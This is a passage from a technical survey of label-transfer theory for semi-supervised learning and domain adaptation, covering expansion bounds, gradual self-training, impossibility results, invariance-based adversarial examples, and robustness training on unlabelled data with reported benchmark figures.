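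A finite set of labelled examples therefore cannot serve as the 1%. With 10,000 labelled points, the nearest one to a new point would still be about 75 steps away, too far to copy its label. The classifier has to be right throughout a region that contains a non-negligible share of the class, and robust across the population. Wei and colleagues extend the result from a sample to the population using a bound for neural networks that depends on the size of the weights and a margin. The margin measures the smallest disturbance to the network's layers that would change its answer. When the margins are large, the number of unlabelled examples needed grows only polynomially with the dimension, whereas earlier methods that reconstructed the clusters from the examples themselves needed exponentially many.

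The researchers illustrate the difference with BigGAN, a network that generates images. For misclassified images, they found correctly classified neighbours by searching everything the network could produce. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 generated images were much further away. This makes expansion plausible for one artificial population of images, but typical examples do not determine the value of h.

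Classes of photographs are not Gaussian clouds, but the calculation also applies to any class that a function produces from a Gaussian, as long as the function stretches or shrinks distances by at most a factor κ. The permitted perturbation then has to be κ times larger. The calculation cannot cover a class in separate pieces. If half of a class has no neighbours in the other half, that half is its own neighbourhood, so h is 1 and the limit hρ/(h − 1) is infinite.

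### When every input has a pseudolabel

Wei and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 is about correcting pseudolabels, the labels a weaker model has given to every input. It applies when the weaker model is wrong on less than a third of each class and groups of inputs no larger than its set of mistakes expand by a factor above 3. The student model minimises a weighted sum of how often it disagrees with the pseudolabels and the share of inputs on which it is not robust.

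The idea is easiest to see for one class and a perfectly robust student that disagrees with a share α of the pseudolabels, just as the true labelling does. Let v be the share of the class on which student and pseudolabel are both wrong. The neighbourhood of these inputs holds at least hv of the class. At most α of that can have wrong pseudolabels, so at least hv − α has right ones, and the robust student contradicts them. The student also contradicts the α − v wrong pseudolabels that it corrects. Together,

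(hv − α) + (α − v) ≤ α,

so v is at most α/(h − 1). The student's mistakes on correctly pseudolabelled inputs can be no more than v either, since corrections use up the other α − v of its disagreement. Its error is therefore at most 2α/(h − 1), which is an improvement on α only if h is above 3.

For students that are not perfectly robust, the theorem gives

error ≤ (2/(h − 1)) · α + (2h/(h − 1)) · μ,

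where α is now the pseudolabels' error rate over all inputs, and h is the smaller of the expansion factor and one divided by the pseudolabels' worst error rate on any class. Tripling the radius in the Gaussian example gives a factor of 6 for groups of up to 16% of a class. If a tenth of each class has wrong pseudolabels and μ is 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.04 + 0.024 = 0.064.

Here α does raise the limit, because the theorem assumes expansion only for groups no larger than the set of pseudolabel mistakes. Wei and colleagues note that if groups of up to half a class expanded, a guarantee like Theorem 3.6 would also hold for robust students trained on pseudolabels.

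The theorem allows up to a third of each class to be wrongly labelled, and inputs without a pseudolabel count towards that third. Lang and colleagues point out that a direct adaptation to weak supervision therefore requires the rule to cover at least two thirds of the inputs. In a two-class problem, labelling the remaining inputs at random would get half of them right, but the rule would still have to cover more than a third of the inputs, so the theorem does not apply at 6% coverage.

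### Classes in several pieces

Many classes consist of separate pieces, such as breeds of dog, and a labelled set may hold mostly some breeds while the unlabelled set holds others. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) builds on an earlier version of Wei and colleagues' paper and relaxes the condition so that only the pieces have to expand. Each piece has a labelled part and an unlabelled part with the same true label, and small changes must connect the two parts. Different pieces of a class need not connect to each other.

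A teacher classifier labels the covered region and may be entirely wrong in the uncovered one. Within the labelled part of each piece, the correct label only has to be more common than any other by a margin γ, so a teacher that is right on 60% of a piece and wrong on 40% in a two-class task has γ = 0.2. There is also a limit, r, on how much more common a piece can be in the uncovered data than in the covered data. If motorcycles make up half of the vehicles in the covered data and nine tenths in the uncovered data, and vehicles are equally common in both, r is 1.8.

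Training picks the classifier that disagrees least with the teacher on covered inputs, among those whose non-robust share is at most μ. (The researchers measure that share on an equal mixture of covered and uncovered data and assume that the true labelling meets the same limit.) Theorem 2.1 then gives

error on uncovered inputs ≤ max((h + 1)/(h − 1), 3) · 8rμ/γ.

The proof repeats the all-or-nothing argument piece by piece. On each piece, the classifier gives nearly all inputs the same answer, and expansion limits the total size of the minorities that get a different one. If the majority answer on a piece is wrong, the classifier disagrees with the teacher more than the true labelling would, by about γ of the piece. But the training procedure could also have chosen the true labelling, so the classifier it chose cannot disagree more in total. The classifier can offset the extra disagreement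 on wrongly labelled pieces only through its few minority answers on other pieces.

The bound goes to zero as μ does, however poor the teacher is, provided γ stays positive. But its constants are large. With h = 1.5, r = 1 and a teacher that is right on 90% of every piece, the bound is 50μ. At μ = 0.02, the value that gave 6% for a single well-connected class, the bound is 100% and therefore useless. For the bound to be 6%, μ would have to be 0.0012. The constants are large partly because the theorem is general. It sets no minimum size for a piece and allows some pieces to be wrong throughout.

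Cai and colleagues also consider the case where covered and uncovered inputs have no direct connection. A third, unlabelled collection can bridge them, and expansion must then hold in that collection instead. For example, reviews that mix English and French might link English film reviews to French ones, if replacing a phrase with its translation counts as a small change. The bound becomes max((h + 1)/(h − 1), 3) · 4κrμ/γ, where κ is at least 1 and grows as the covered or uncovered inputs become rarer within the third collection. If English reviews are 1% of the positive reviews in that collection, κ is at least 100, and μ must be correspondingly small.

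The researchers' main experiment used ENTITY-30, an image task whose broad classes contain different subclasses in the labelled and unlabelled data. All the classifiers started from the same pretrained network. Training on the labelled images alone gave 56.7% accuracy on the unlabelled ones. MDD, the better of two methods that make the network's representations of the two sets of images statistically similar, reached 64.0%. FixMatch, which penalises different answers to mildly and heavily altered copies of an image, reached 72.6%. On two other datasets, where the labelled and unlabelled images differed mainly in style, adding FixMatch to MDD gained only 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points. The ENTITY-30 result fits the theory, but the researchers did not measure h or μ. FixMatch also trains on its own predictions, so consistency may not explain all of its gain.

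### Retraining at every step

So far a single classifier has had to be robust along the whole way. Another approach is to retrain it at each step, when the unlabelled data come in a natural order. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, study data that drift from a labelled stage 0 to an unlabelled stage T. The current classifier assigns pseudolabels to the next stage, a new classifier trains on them, and the procedure repeats. In the notation of *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), where h_t is the classifier at stage t and S_t the unlabelled inputs of that stage, each round computes

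h_t = the classifier f that minimises the sum of ℓ(f(x), h_{t−1}(x)) over x in S_t,

with ℓ as the loss function. (This h has nothing to do with the expansion factor.)

Kumar and colleagues' theory covers linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most R. If such a classifier's output for an input has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, its prediction stays correct within a distance of 1/R of that input. This margin serves as the measure of robustness. The drift is gradual if the inputs of consecutive stages can be matched within each class so that none moves further than s, where s is less than 1/R. The share of each class must also stay the same.

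They measure performance by the ramp loss, which is 1 for an input on the wrong side, 0 for one beyond the margin, and in between for the rest. If L is the old classifier's loss on the old stage and L* the lowest loss any allowed classifier could have on the new one, the new classifier's loss is at most

(2/(1 − sR)) · L + L* + a sampling term that shrinks as 1/√n,

where n is the number of unlabelled examples. An input that moves by s can lose at most sR of its output, so only inputs whose old loss was at least 1 − sR can end up with a wrong pseudolabel. Their share is at most L/(1 − sR). The factor 2 is there because wrong pseudolabels do damage twice. They raise the training loss that even a good classifier has, and they hide mistakes that the new classifier makes by copying them.

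Over T stages the factors multiply, and the loss is at most

(2/(1 − sR))^(T+1) · (L₀ + sampling term),

where L₀ is the initial loss. If each stage moves inputs by half the margin, the factor is 4. With unlimited data, an initial loss of 0.1% then gives a limit of about 26% after three stages and more than 100% after four. Even for tiny movements the factor is at least 2, and the limit passes 100% after nine stages.

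Kumar and colleagues show that this growth can happen. They construct sequences in which the loss after 2T stages is at least the smaller of one half and ½ · 2^T · L₀, so 20 stages can raise an initial loss of 0.1% to 50%. The all-or-nothing result avoids this growth because it does not train each classifier on the previous one's mistaken labels and because it assumes expansion. Kumar and colleagues' margin condition allows a small group of mistakes to fall where training on them causes more mistakes in the next round.

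Growth depends strongly on the data. If the stages are all identical, the loss is at most (T + 1) · L₀. If the classes can be separated perfectly and data are unlimited, an initial loss of zero stays at zero. When the two classes are round Gaussian clouds that move slowly enough, a classifier that starts close to the best one becomes exactly the best one at every later stage, again with unlimited data. (This last result assumes that each round finds the best nearby classifier, which the researchers do not prove for actual training.)

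Their experiments used small convolutional networks, which the theory does not cover. In one, the networks recognised handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, with labels only for rotations up to 5 degrees. In the other, they classified high-school portraits by gender, with labels for photographs from 1905 to 1935 and a test on those from 1969 to 1973.

| Method | Accuracy on rotated digits | Accuracy on late portraits |
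|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final stage only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all stages pooled | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

To test the role of small changes more directly, the researchers replaced the intermediate rotations in the digit experiment with mixtures of the first and last stages, adding a few more strongly rotated digits each time. Consecutive stages were similar overall, but no digit had a slightly rotated counterpart in the next stage. Gradual self-training got 33.5%, about the same as ignoring the intermediate stages. So in this task, changing the overall mixture gradually was not enough without small changes to the inputs.

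In another variant, the researchers rotated 2,000 digits by 3 degrees at a time over 20 stages, and final accuracy was 93.1%. The worst-case bound would be useless long before the last stage. When they turned off regularisation (dropout and batch normalisation) during self-training, accuracy fell to 55.7%, and using 20,000 digits did not close the gap. The theory predicts that regularisation stays important even with unlimited data, because an unregularised classifier can fit its own pseudolabels perfectly without changing.

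Later work replaces the multiplying errors with sums, under stronger assumptions. *Pave Your Own Path* (2025) adapts classifiers from a labelled graph to an unlabelled one by constructing intermediate graphs. Its bound has the form

final error ≤ initial error + aT + D/T^(q−1),

where a is the training error that each stage adds, D grows with the distance between the two graphs, and q is an exponent in how that distance is measured. The last term falls with T because T small moves, each costing its length to the power q, cost less than one large move when q is above 1. With q = 2, a = 0.005 and D = 0.5, the added error is 0.505 for one stage, 0.10 for ten and 0.26 for fifty. A classifier that is robust to the shift has a small D and needs fewer stages.

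*Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) also adds up terms along the path. One term measures how far the inputs move, and another measures how much the correct labelling changes from stage to stage. The paper assumes that the labelling changes little because the method generates its intermediate stages by gradual transformations. But a generated image halfway between a 3 and an 8 may have no clear label to pass on.

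*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) presents a method that learns a continuous flow carrying inputs from the labelled stage to the final one. The method reaches 97.0% on rotated digits and 87.6% on the portraits, although its set-up may differ from that of Kumar and colleagues. It still depends on real intermediate data, and leaving out the intermediate stage caused the largest loss of accuracy on the rotated digits.

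## Choosing what counts as a small change

Widening the neighbourhood gives every group of inputs more neighbours, which makes it easier for a class to expand, but the neighbourhood may then include inputs of another class. The definition of a small change therefore has to link inputs within a class without linking inputs from different classes.

To keep classes apart, Wei and colleagues assume separation, which limits the non-robust share of the true labelling y. If B(x) is the set of inputs that one permitted change can produce from x, the condition is

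P(some x′ in B(x) has y(x′) ≠ y(x)) < μ.

When B(x) is a ball of radius r, neighbours can be up to 2r apart.

In a simple example, four round clusters of points lie at the corners of a rectangle, with two positive clusters on the left and two negative ones on the right. Clusters of the same class are 2 units apart, the classes are 5 units apart, and only the two lower clusters have labels. If neighbours can be at most 1 unit apart, no chain of neighbours connects a lower cluster to an upper one. If they can be 4 units apart, each upper cluster is linked only to the labelled cluster of its own class. At 6 units, the two classes are also linked, so a classifier that is robust everywhere must give all four clusters the same answer.

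A distance just above 2 units would be of little use, because only points at the edges of the clusters would be neighbours. Suppose the lower positive cluster, which is half of its class, has neighbours in only 1% of the upper positive cluster. Its neighbourhood is then 50.5% of the class, so h is at most 1.01 and the error limit hρ/(h − 1) is at least 101ρ. To bring that limit down to 10%, the classifier would have to be robust on 99.9% of the class.

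If we swap the two distances, so that the classes are 2 units apart and clusters of the same class are 5 apart, no radius works, because any radius that links the clusters of a class also links the classes. A neighbourhood that allows 6 units of vertical movement but only 1 unit of horizontal movement does work. Choosing it requires knowing that vertical position is irrelevant to the class.

### Two labellings of an isolated cluster

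In the first arrangement, with neighbours at most 1 unit apart, let g be the labelling that makes the upper-left cluster positive and the upper-right one negative, and let g′ be the reverse. Both are perfectly robust and agree with every label in the lower clusters. The unlabelled points are the same in either case, so a learner cannot determine from its data which labelling is true. Since g and g′ differ on every uncovered point, a classifier's error rates on those points under the two labellings add up to 1. At least one of these rates is therefore 50% or more, which is no better than the expected error rate of a coin toss.

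A linear classifier fitted to the lower clusters would probably extend its boundary straight up, and so classify every uncovered point correctly under g and incorrectly under g′. The classifier's success under g would come from the shape of its boundary, since robustness fits both labellings equally well.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove results of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Domain adaptation means learning from labels in one distribution, the source, to classify inputs from another, the target. In one of their constructions, evenly spaced points fill the interval from 0 to 1. The odd-numbered points are the source and all have the label 0. The even-numbered points are the target, and their labels are either all 1 or all 0. Every stretch of the interval holds nearly equal shares of source and target, so a classifier with a single threshold can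 barely tell the two distributions apart. Yet for every learner and every sample size, at least one of the two labellings gives the learner at least a 50% chance of an error of 50% or more.

A second theorem assumes that some classifier in the family has low error on both source and target, but not that source and target are similar. That isn't enough either, although earlier work had shown that the two assumptions together are. Both theorems also assume covariate shift, which means that an input has the same label whether it comes from the source or the target. When source and target share no inputs, this assumption doesn't constrain the target's labels.

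In the construction with evenly spaced points, robustness selects g′ over g if the distance allowed between neighbours exceeds the spacing between adjacent points. In that case, g′ is robust everywhere and g is robust nowhere, so a robust learner that fits the source labels predicts 0 everywhere. It is right on the whole target if g′ is the true labelling and wrong on the whole target if g is. The separation assumption rules out g, but unlabelled data cannot confirm that assumption.

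These are worst-case results. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead average over a prior probability distribution for the source, the target and the labelling. The best learner gives each input its most probable label in the light of all the data, and its expected error is

1 − E[probability of the most probable label].

If g and g′ are equally likely, the error is one half even with unlimited data. If g has a prior probability of 0.9, the error falls to 0.1, but the improvement comes entirely from prior knowledge of the task.

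*Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál) concludes that, roughly speaking, unlabelled examples cannot improve sample-size guarantees without very strong assumptions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) finds that even under strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some of its settings, however, unlabelled data do help, because most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target. Wei and colleagues' polynomial sample sizes don't contradict this, because they also assume expansion, separation and large network margins.

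### Gaps between classes in image datasets

Researchers can partly measure whether a pixel change is small enough to keep classes apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues did so in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) for four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and a subset of the ImageNet photographs. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the smallest distances between images of different classes with the change that robustness experiments usually allow.

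| Dataset | Smallest gap from test to training images | Smallest gap within the training set | Usual allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images, such as 3 of the 73,257 in SVHN. Separation requires a gap of at least twice the allowed change. All four datasets meet that condition, since their gaps within the training set are between 3 and 36 times the allowed change.

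Yang and colleagues also prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at radius r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. After a change of size r, an input is at most r from its own class and at least r from any other, so its own class is still at least as near as any other. They conclude that the accuracy usually lost in robust training is the fault of current training methods, since the data allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

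Classes can be closer together in the full population than in the finite samples measured, but not farther apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that very close pairs must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. That would be enough for a theorem that tolerates a share μ of exceptions. The larger gap in the evidence for label transfer is that the table doesn't measure links within a class, and a change of 0.031 may be safe for CIFAR-10 only because it links hardly any images.

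### Digits that change class within the allowed distance

Real MNIST digits of different classes differ by at least 0.737 at some pixel, but a much smaller change can turn one digit into another. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study changes that alter the true class but not the classifier's answer. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes, found the closest match, and moved the test digit towards it as far as a set limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them gave the digit the same new label.

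With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the automatic method succeeded on 21% of digits and the manual one on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. A separate method could change each pixel by any amount, but changed only about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. It succeeded on 55% of digits.

Robust classifiers did worse than ordinary ones on the changed digits. At the 0.3 limit, an ordinary network agreed with the human majority on 33% of the successfully changed digits, whereas a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 agreed on none. For another network, a mathematical proof guarantees that it keeps the correct test label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the 100 automatically altered digits and 12% of the 50 manually altered ones. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label stays correct under any change of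 that size, and people label some of the changed digits differently.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues had already reported the 55% and 21% success rates in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), with robust classifiers agreeing with people on fewer than 58% and 5% of the changed digits respectively. They also give the simple example of a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with a threshold at 0.5. This classifier resists most small changes to brightness, but a faint stroke below the threshold disappears, so an image people read as a 4 can become identical to one they read as a 1.

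How much this matters for label transfer depends on whether the altered digits occur in practice. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. If the uncovered region contains only digits like these, the labels of the images in between don't affect the theorems, and assigning each image to the nearest class is as good as any other choice. If the altered digits occur there, however rarely, the true labelling is non-robust at the 0.3 limit on about a fifth of digits or more, so μ is at least 0.2. The theorem of Wei and colleagues that uses no labels requires every class to hold more than 2μ of the inputs. Each of the ten digits would then have to make up more than 40% of the inputs, which is impossible.

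Test accuracy may not reveal the problem. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than one half predicts the digit 8 fairly well, although this count has little to do with what makes an 8. A change of 0.4 per pixel does not destroy its predictive value. Tramèr and colleagues build a toy task around such features. The true class is the sign of a feature that always has size ½, so a change of more than ½ can reverse it. A second feature has size 1. With one choice of parameters, its sign matches the class on 95% of a cleaned-up dataset but on only 50.5% of the original population.

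A classifier that uses only the second feature is robust to changes of up to 0.99 and is 95% accurate on the cleaned data. A classifier that uses the true feature is not robust to changes that large on any input. If labels exist only for the cleaned data, requiring robustness at 0.99 favours the second-feature classifier, even though its accuracy is close to chance on all other data. At a radius below ½, the classifier that uses the true feature is also robust, and it is the more accurate of the two.

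### Samples, populations and a search through BigGAN

Expansion is harder to measure than separation because sampled images are almost never neighbours under a pixel ball. Suppose each image's neighbourhood contains 10⁻³⁰ of its class. A sample of a million images has about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so we would expect about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ neighbouring pairs. Every image in the sample is therefore isolated, and h is 1. But in the population, a group that makes up 10% of the class contains so many images that their neighbourhoods can together cover far more than 10%. A finite sample therefore makes classes look both better separated and less connected than they are.

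Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by using BigGAN's output as the population. They grouped its images into ten broad classes, such as dogs, cars and fungi, and trained a classifier that misclassified 6.26% of them. Starting from each of 200 generated images per class, they searched for a generator input that produced a nearby misclassified image. For 20% of the starting images, they found one within a distance of 19.765 (the square root of the summed squared differences over all pixel values). At that distance, the neighbourhood of the misclassified images covers about 20% of the population, 3.2 times the share that is misclassified.

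The result supports expansion for only one group, the mistakes of one classifier, while the theorems require it for every group up to a given size. The distance is also larger than suggested by the paper's figure of an average change of 0.024 per pixel. That figure appears to be the squared distance divided by the number of pixels. The root-mean-square change is about 0.089 per colour value, or 23 brightness steps out of 255. For two images that far apart to be neighbours, the classifier has to be robust to changes of up to half that distance, about 9.9. A common limit lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps, which gives a distance of at most about 7 in an image of this size.

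It is also unclear whether classes stay separate at such distances. The neighbours that the search found looked very similar to the starting images. But Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch at a distance of 19, and another in which a strawberry replaces a hermit crab at 22. Random noise of the same size is barely visible. A ball of radius 22 around either original photograph would contain the altered version, and a classifier robust across that ball would have to give both versions the same label. The comparison is rough because the two papers may use different image sizes.

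Wei and colleagues also tested whether such links help in training. They used the classifier's answers as pseudolabels for 10,000 new images per class and trained a second classifier to fit them while keeping its answers stable under small changes. Accuracy rose from 93.74% to 95.69%. The second classifier was also right on 67% of the misclassified images from the search, excluding those almost identical to their starting image. It was right more often on images closer to their starting image. None of these images or their starting images were in its training data, so the corrections carried over to new parts of the population, as the theory predicts.

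### What each kind of neighbourhood assumes

Choosing a pixel ball requires the least knowledge of the task. It assumes that faint changes don't affect the class and treats every pixel alike. That assumption fails for photographs with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small total change. The ball also leaves out changes that preserve the class, such as moving a cat a few pixels to the left, which can greatly alter thousands of pixel values.

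Restricting the ball to images that a generator can produce, as in the BigGAN search, removes most changes that look like noise. The neighbourhood then depends on what the generator learned from its training images, so an image of a kind of cat that BigGAN never produces has no neighbours.

Augmentations such as crops, rotations and colour changes alter an input in ways that someone has judged harmless. Wei and colleagues let B(x) contain every augmented copy of x and a small ball around each. Stronger augmentation then raises h, and they suggest this explains why it often improves results. But whether an augmentation is harmless depends on the task. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring the letter b turns it into a d.

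Tramèr and colleagues tried using augmentation to make networks label their altered digits as people do. They trained networks against an opponent that slightly rotates and shifts a digit before adding noise. These networks agreed with people more often than networks trained against noise alone, but when the permitted noise was large, they still agreed less often than an ordinary network.

The number of changed words is a poor measure of how small a change to a text is, since adding "not" can reverse a review. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaushik and colleagues in which people made the smallest edits that would change a document's meaning. A paraphrase can replace nearly every word and still keep the meaning, so it can link reviews with little wording in common. Whoever writes the paraphrases, whether a person or a language model, then supplies the knowledge of the task. If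 a model sometimes turns mild praise into mild criticism, separation fails on those reviews. The same paraphrases would be unsuitable for identifying a review's author, because rewording removes the evidence of who wrote it.

Distance in a learned representation, such as the hidden activations of a pretrained network, can link inputs that no simple rule would connect, but using it assumes that the network has kept the distinctions the task needs. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that they could change the class content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the hidden activations. The original and altered images are then at distance zero, so even the smallest radius includes both. Robustly trained networks may be less prone to this problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite work showing that it is hard to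 find images of different classes that such a network scores almost identically at its final layer.

Training a representation to make source and target look alike does not solve the problem either. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the learned features have the same distribution in both, the classifier has low error on the source, and transfer still fails. In the four-cluster picture, such features could place the unlabelled positive cluster on top of the labelled negative one, so that the distributions match but every transferred label is wrong.

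A perfect distance would place every input closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every input by its nearest example. Label transfer works with a much weaker distance. In Wei and colleagues' Gaussian example, the guarantee holds even though two members of the same class are typically much further apart than the centres of different classes need to be. The guarantee depends only on the inputs closest to each other, which must nearly always belong to the same class.

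## Training for robustness where there are no labels

The bounds on label transfer are useful only if ρ, the share of inputs where the classifier is not robust, is small in the uncovered region. The standard way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which replaces each training input with a nearby version that the classifier handles badly. For an input x with label y, it minimises

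the largest value of ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in B(x),

where ℓ is the loss function and B(x) is the set of permitted changes. (In practice a program adjusts the input step by step in the direction that raises the loss, so it finds the maximum only approximately.)

This loss contains the label y. *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lo and Patel, 2022) gives this as the reason conventional adversarial training is of limited use on an unlabelled target. One could still train on the covered inputs, but the resulting robustness often fails to carry over even to new inputs of the same kind. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) cites a network that stays correct under changes of up to 8 brightness steps on nearly 100% of its CIFAR-10 training images, but on only 46% of test images. It classifies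 87% of the unchanged test images correctly, so it is right but not robust on 41% of test images. With ρ at least 0.41, the error bound from Theorem B.3 is at least 41%, although the network's actual error is 13%.

Robustness does not depend on the true label, though, so training can enforce it on unlabelled inputs. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, make this precise. If some permitted change leads f to a wrong answer, then either f was wrong before the change or the change altered its answer. It follows that

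share of inputs that some change can make wrong ≤ ρ + err(f, y).

Only the second term needs labels. The first term is the same ρ as in the transfer bounds, and anyone with enough unlabelled inputs can try to reduce it.

### The network's own answer as the label

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, replace the missing label with the network's current answer. Let p(x) be the probabilities that the network gives to the possible labels of x, and p̂(x) the same probabilities from a frozen copy of it. The loss for x is

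the largest value of KL(p̂(x) ‖ p(x + r)) over all changes r of length at most ε.

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The training objective is the ordinary loss on the labelled inputs plus the average of this loss over all inputs, labelled and unlabelled.

Finding the worst r takes a small trick. The divergence is at its minimum when r = 0, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction to follow. The algorithm therefore

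1. draws a random direction,
2. moves the input a tiny distance in that direction (10⁻⁶ in the experiments) and computes the gradient of the divergence there, and
3. rescales that gradient to length ε and uses it as r.

Repeating the second step would bring the direction closer to the one in which the divergence curves most steeply, but one round was enough in practice. The method takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

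To find out whether the search matters, the researchers also trained networks with random changes of the same length. These are the error rates on test images:

| Dataset and number of labels | Random changes | Virtual adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |

So robustness on unlabelled images improves ordinary accuracy, and searching for bad changes works better than choosing changes at random. But the labelled images in these experiments were a random sample of the whole dataset, so every common kind of image had some labels. That makes the task much easier than classifying images in a region with no labels.

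### Labels from another dataset

A harder test is to take the labels from one dataset and measure accuracy on a different one. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, did this with a method called VADA. It minimises a weighted sum of

- the ordinary loss on the labelled source images,
- a feature-matching term, which makes the network's internal features for source and target hard to tell apart,
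- the virtual adversarial loss on the source images, and
- the virtual adversarial loss on the target images, plus the entropy of the network's predictions there.

Entropy is zero when the network assigns all its probability to one class, so reducing entropy pushes the decision boundary away from the target images. But without the adversarial loss, a network can reach zero entropy on every training image and still predict a different class for an input very close to one of them.

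A second stage, DIRT-T, starts from the VADA network and stops using the source labels, because the classifier that does best on both datasets together may not do best on the target. In each round, a new network is trained to minimise the two target losses plus a penalty for departing from the previous network's predictions.

The table gives ordinary accuracy on the target for five of their seven image tasks. STL-10, like CIFAR-10, is a set of object photographs, and the two share nine classes.

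| Source → target | Source labels only | Feature matching | VADA without adversarial losses | VADA | VADA, then DIRT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → SVHN | 40.9% | 60.6% | 66.8% | 73.3% | 76.5% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 82.4% | 68.3% | 83.1% | 94.5% | 99.4% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 62.7% | 68.6% | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 77.0% | 78.1% | 79.1% | 78.3% | not reported |
| Synthetic → real traffic signs | 86.2% | 97.5% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

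The difference between the third and fourth columns of figures shows the effect of the adversarial losses alone. It ranges from −0.8 to 11.4 percentage points across the seven tasks. On MNIST → SVHN, the adversarial losses account for 6.5 of the 32.4 points that VADA gains over source labels alone, and the rest comes from feature matching and entropy. Preprocessing matters even more on that task. For all these figures, the researchers first evened out the images' brightness and contrast, and without that step the final accuracy on this task drops from 76.5% to 54.5%.

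Another of their experiments is more relevant to the theory. When they matched features at one middle layer, the source and target features became nearly indistinguishable and source accuracy was 97.0%, but target accuracy was only 40.0%. The network had presumably matched many target digits with source digits of the wrong class. When they added VADA's other losses, the features matched about as closely and source accuracy was about the same, but target accuracy rose to 61.5%. We would expect this if requiring robust and confident answers on target inputs rules out some of the wrong matches.

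The method also helps with data other than images. One task was to identify people's movements from Wi-Fi signals, with labels from one room and testing in another. Accuracy was 35.7% with source labels only, 38.0% with feature matching and 53.0% with VADA.

The researchers used 1,000 labelled target images per image task to choose the loss weights, so the method still relied on some target labels. They also did not measure ρ, so it is unclear how robust the networks became on the target.

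### Augmented copies instead of a search

FixMatch, the method behind the gain that Cai and colleagues found on ENTITY-30, uses augmentations instead of searching for an adversarial change. It makes a mildly altered copy and a heavily altered copy of each unlabelled image. If the network gives some label a high enough probability on the mild copy, FixMatch uses that label as a pseudolabel for the heavy copy and trains on it with the usual loss for labelled examples. Otherwise the image adds nothing to the loss in that step.

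Heavy augmentations can link images that no small pixel change would. But training uses only a few randomly augmented copies of each image, and a network can classify nearly all of them correctly while some rare alteration still changes its prediction.

Shu and colleagues compare DIRT-T with an augmentation-based consistency method by French and colleagues (2017). On MNIST → SVHN, that method gained 18.1 points over its own source-only baseline, and DIRT-T gained 35.6. From synthetic house numbers to real ones, the augmentation-based method gained more, 10.6 points against 7.6, so neither kind of neighbourhood is better for every task.

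### Robust self-training

In the methods so far, the network's answers on unlabelled inputs keep changing during training. Robust self-training fixes them in advance. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, train an ordinary classifier on the labelled data, use it to pseudolabel the unlabelled data, and then train a final classifier on both sets with the loss

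−log p(y | x) + β · (the largest value of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) over all x′ in B(x)),

where y is the true label or the pseudolabel and β sets the weight of robustness.

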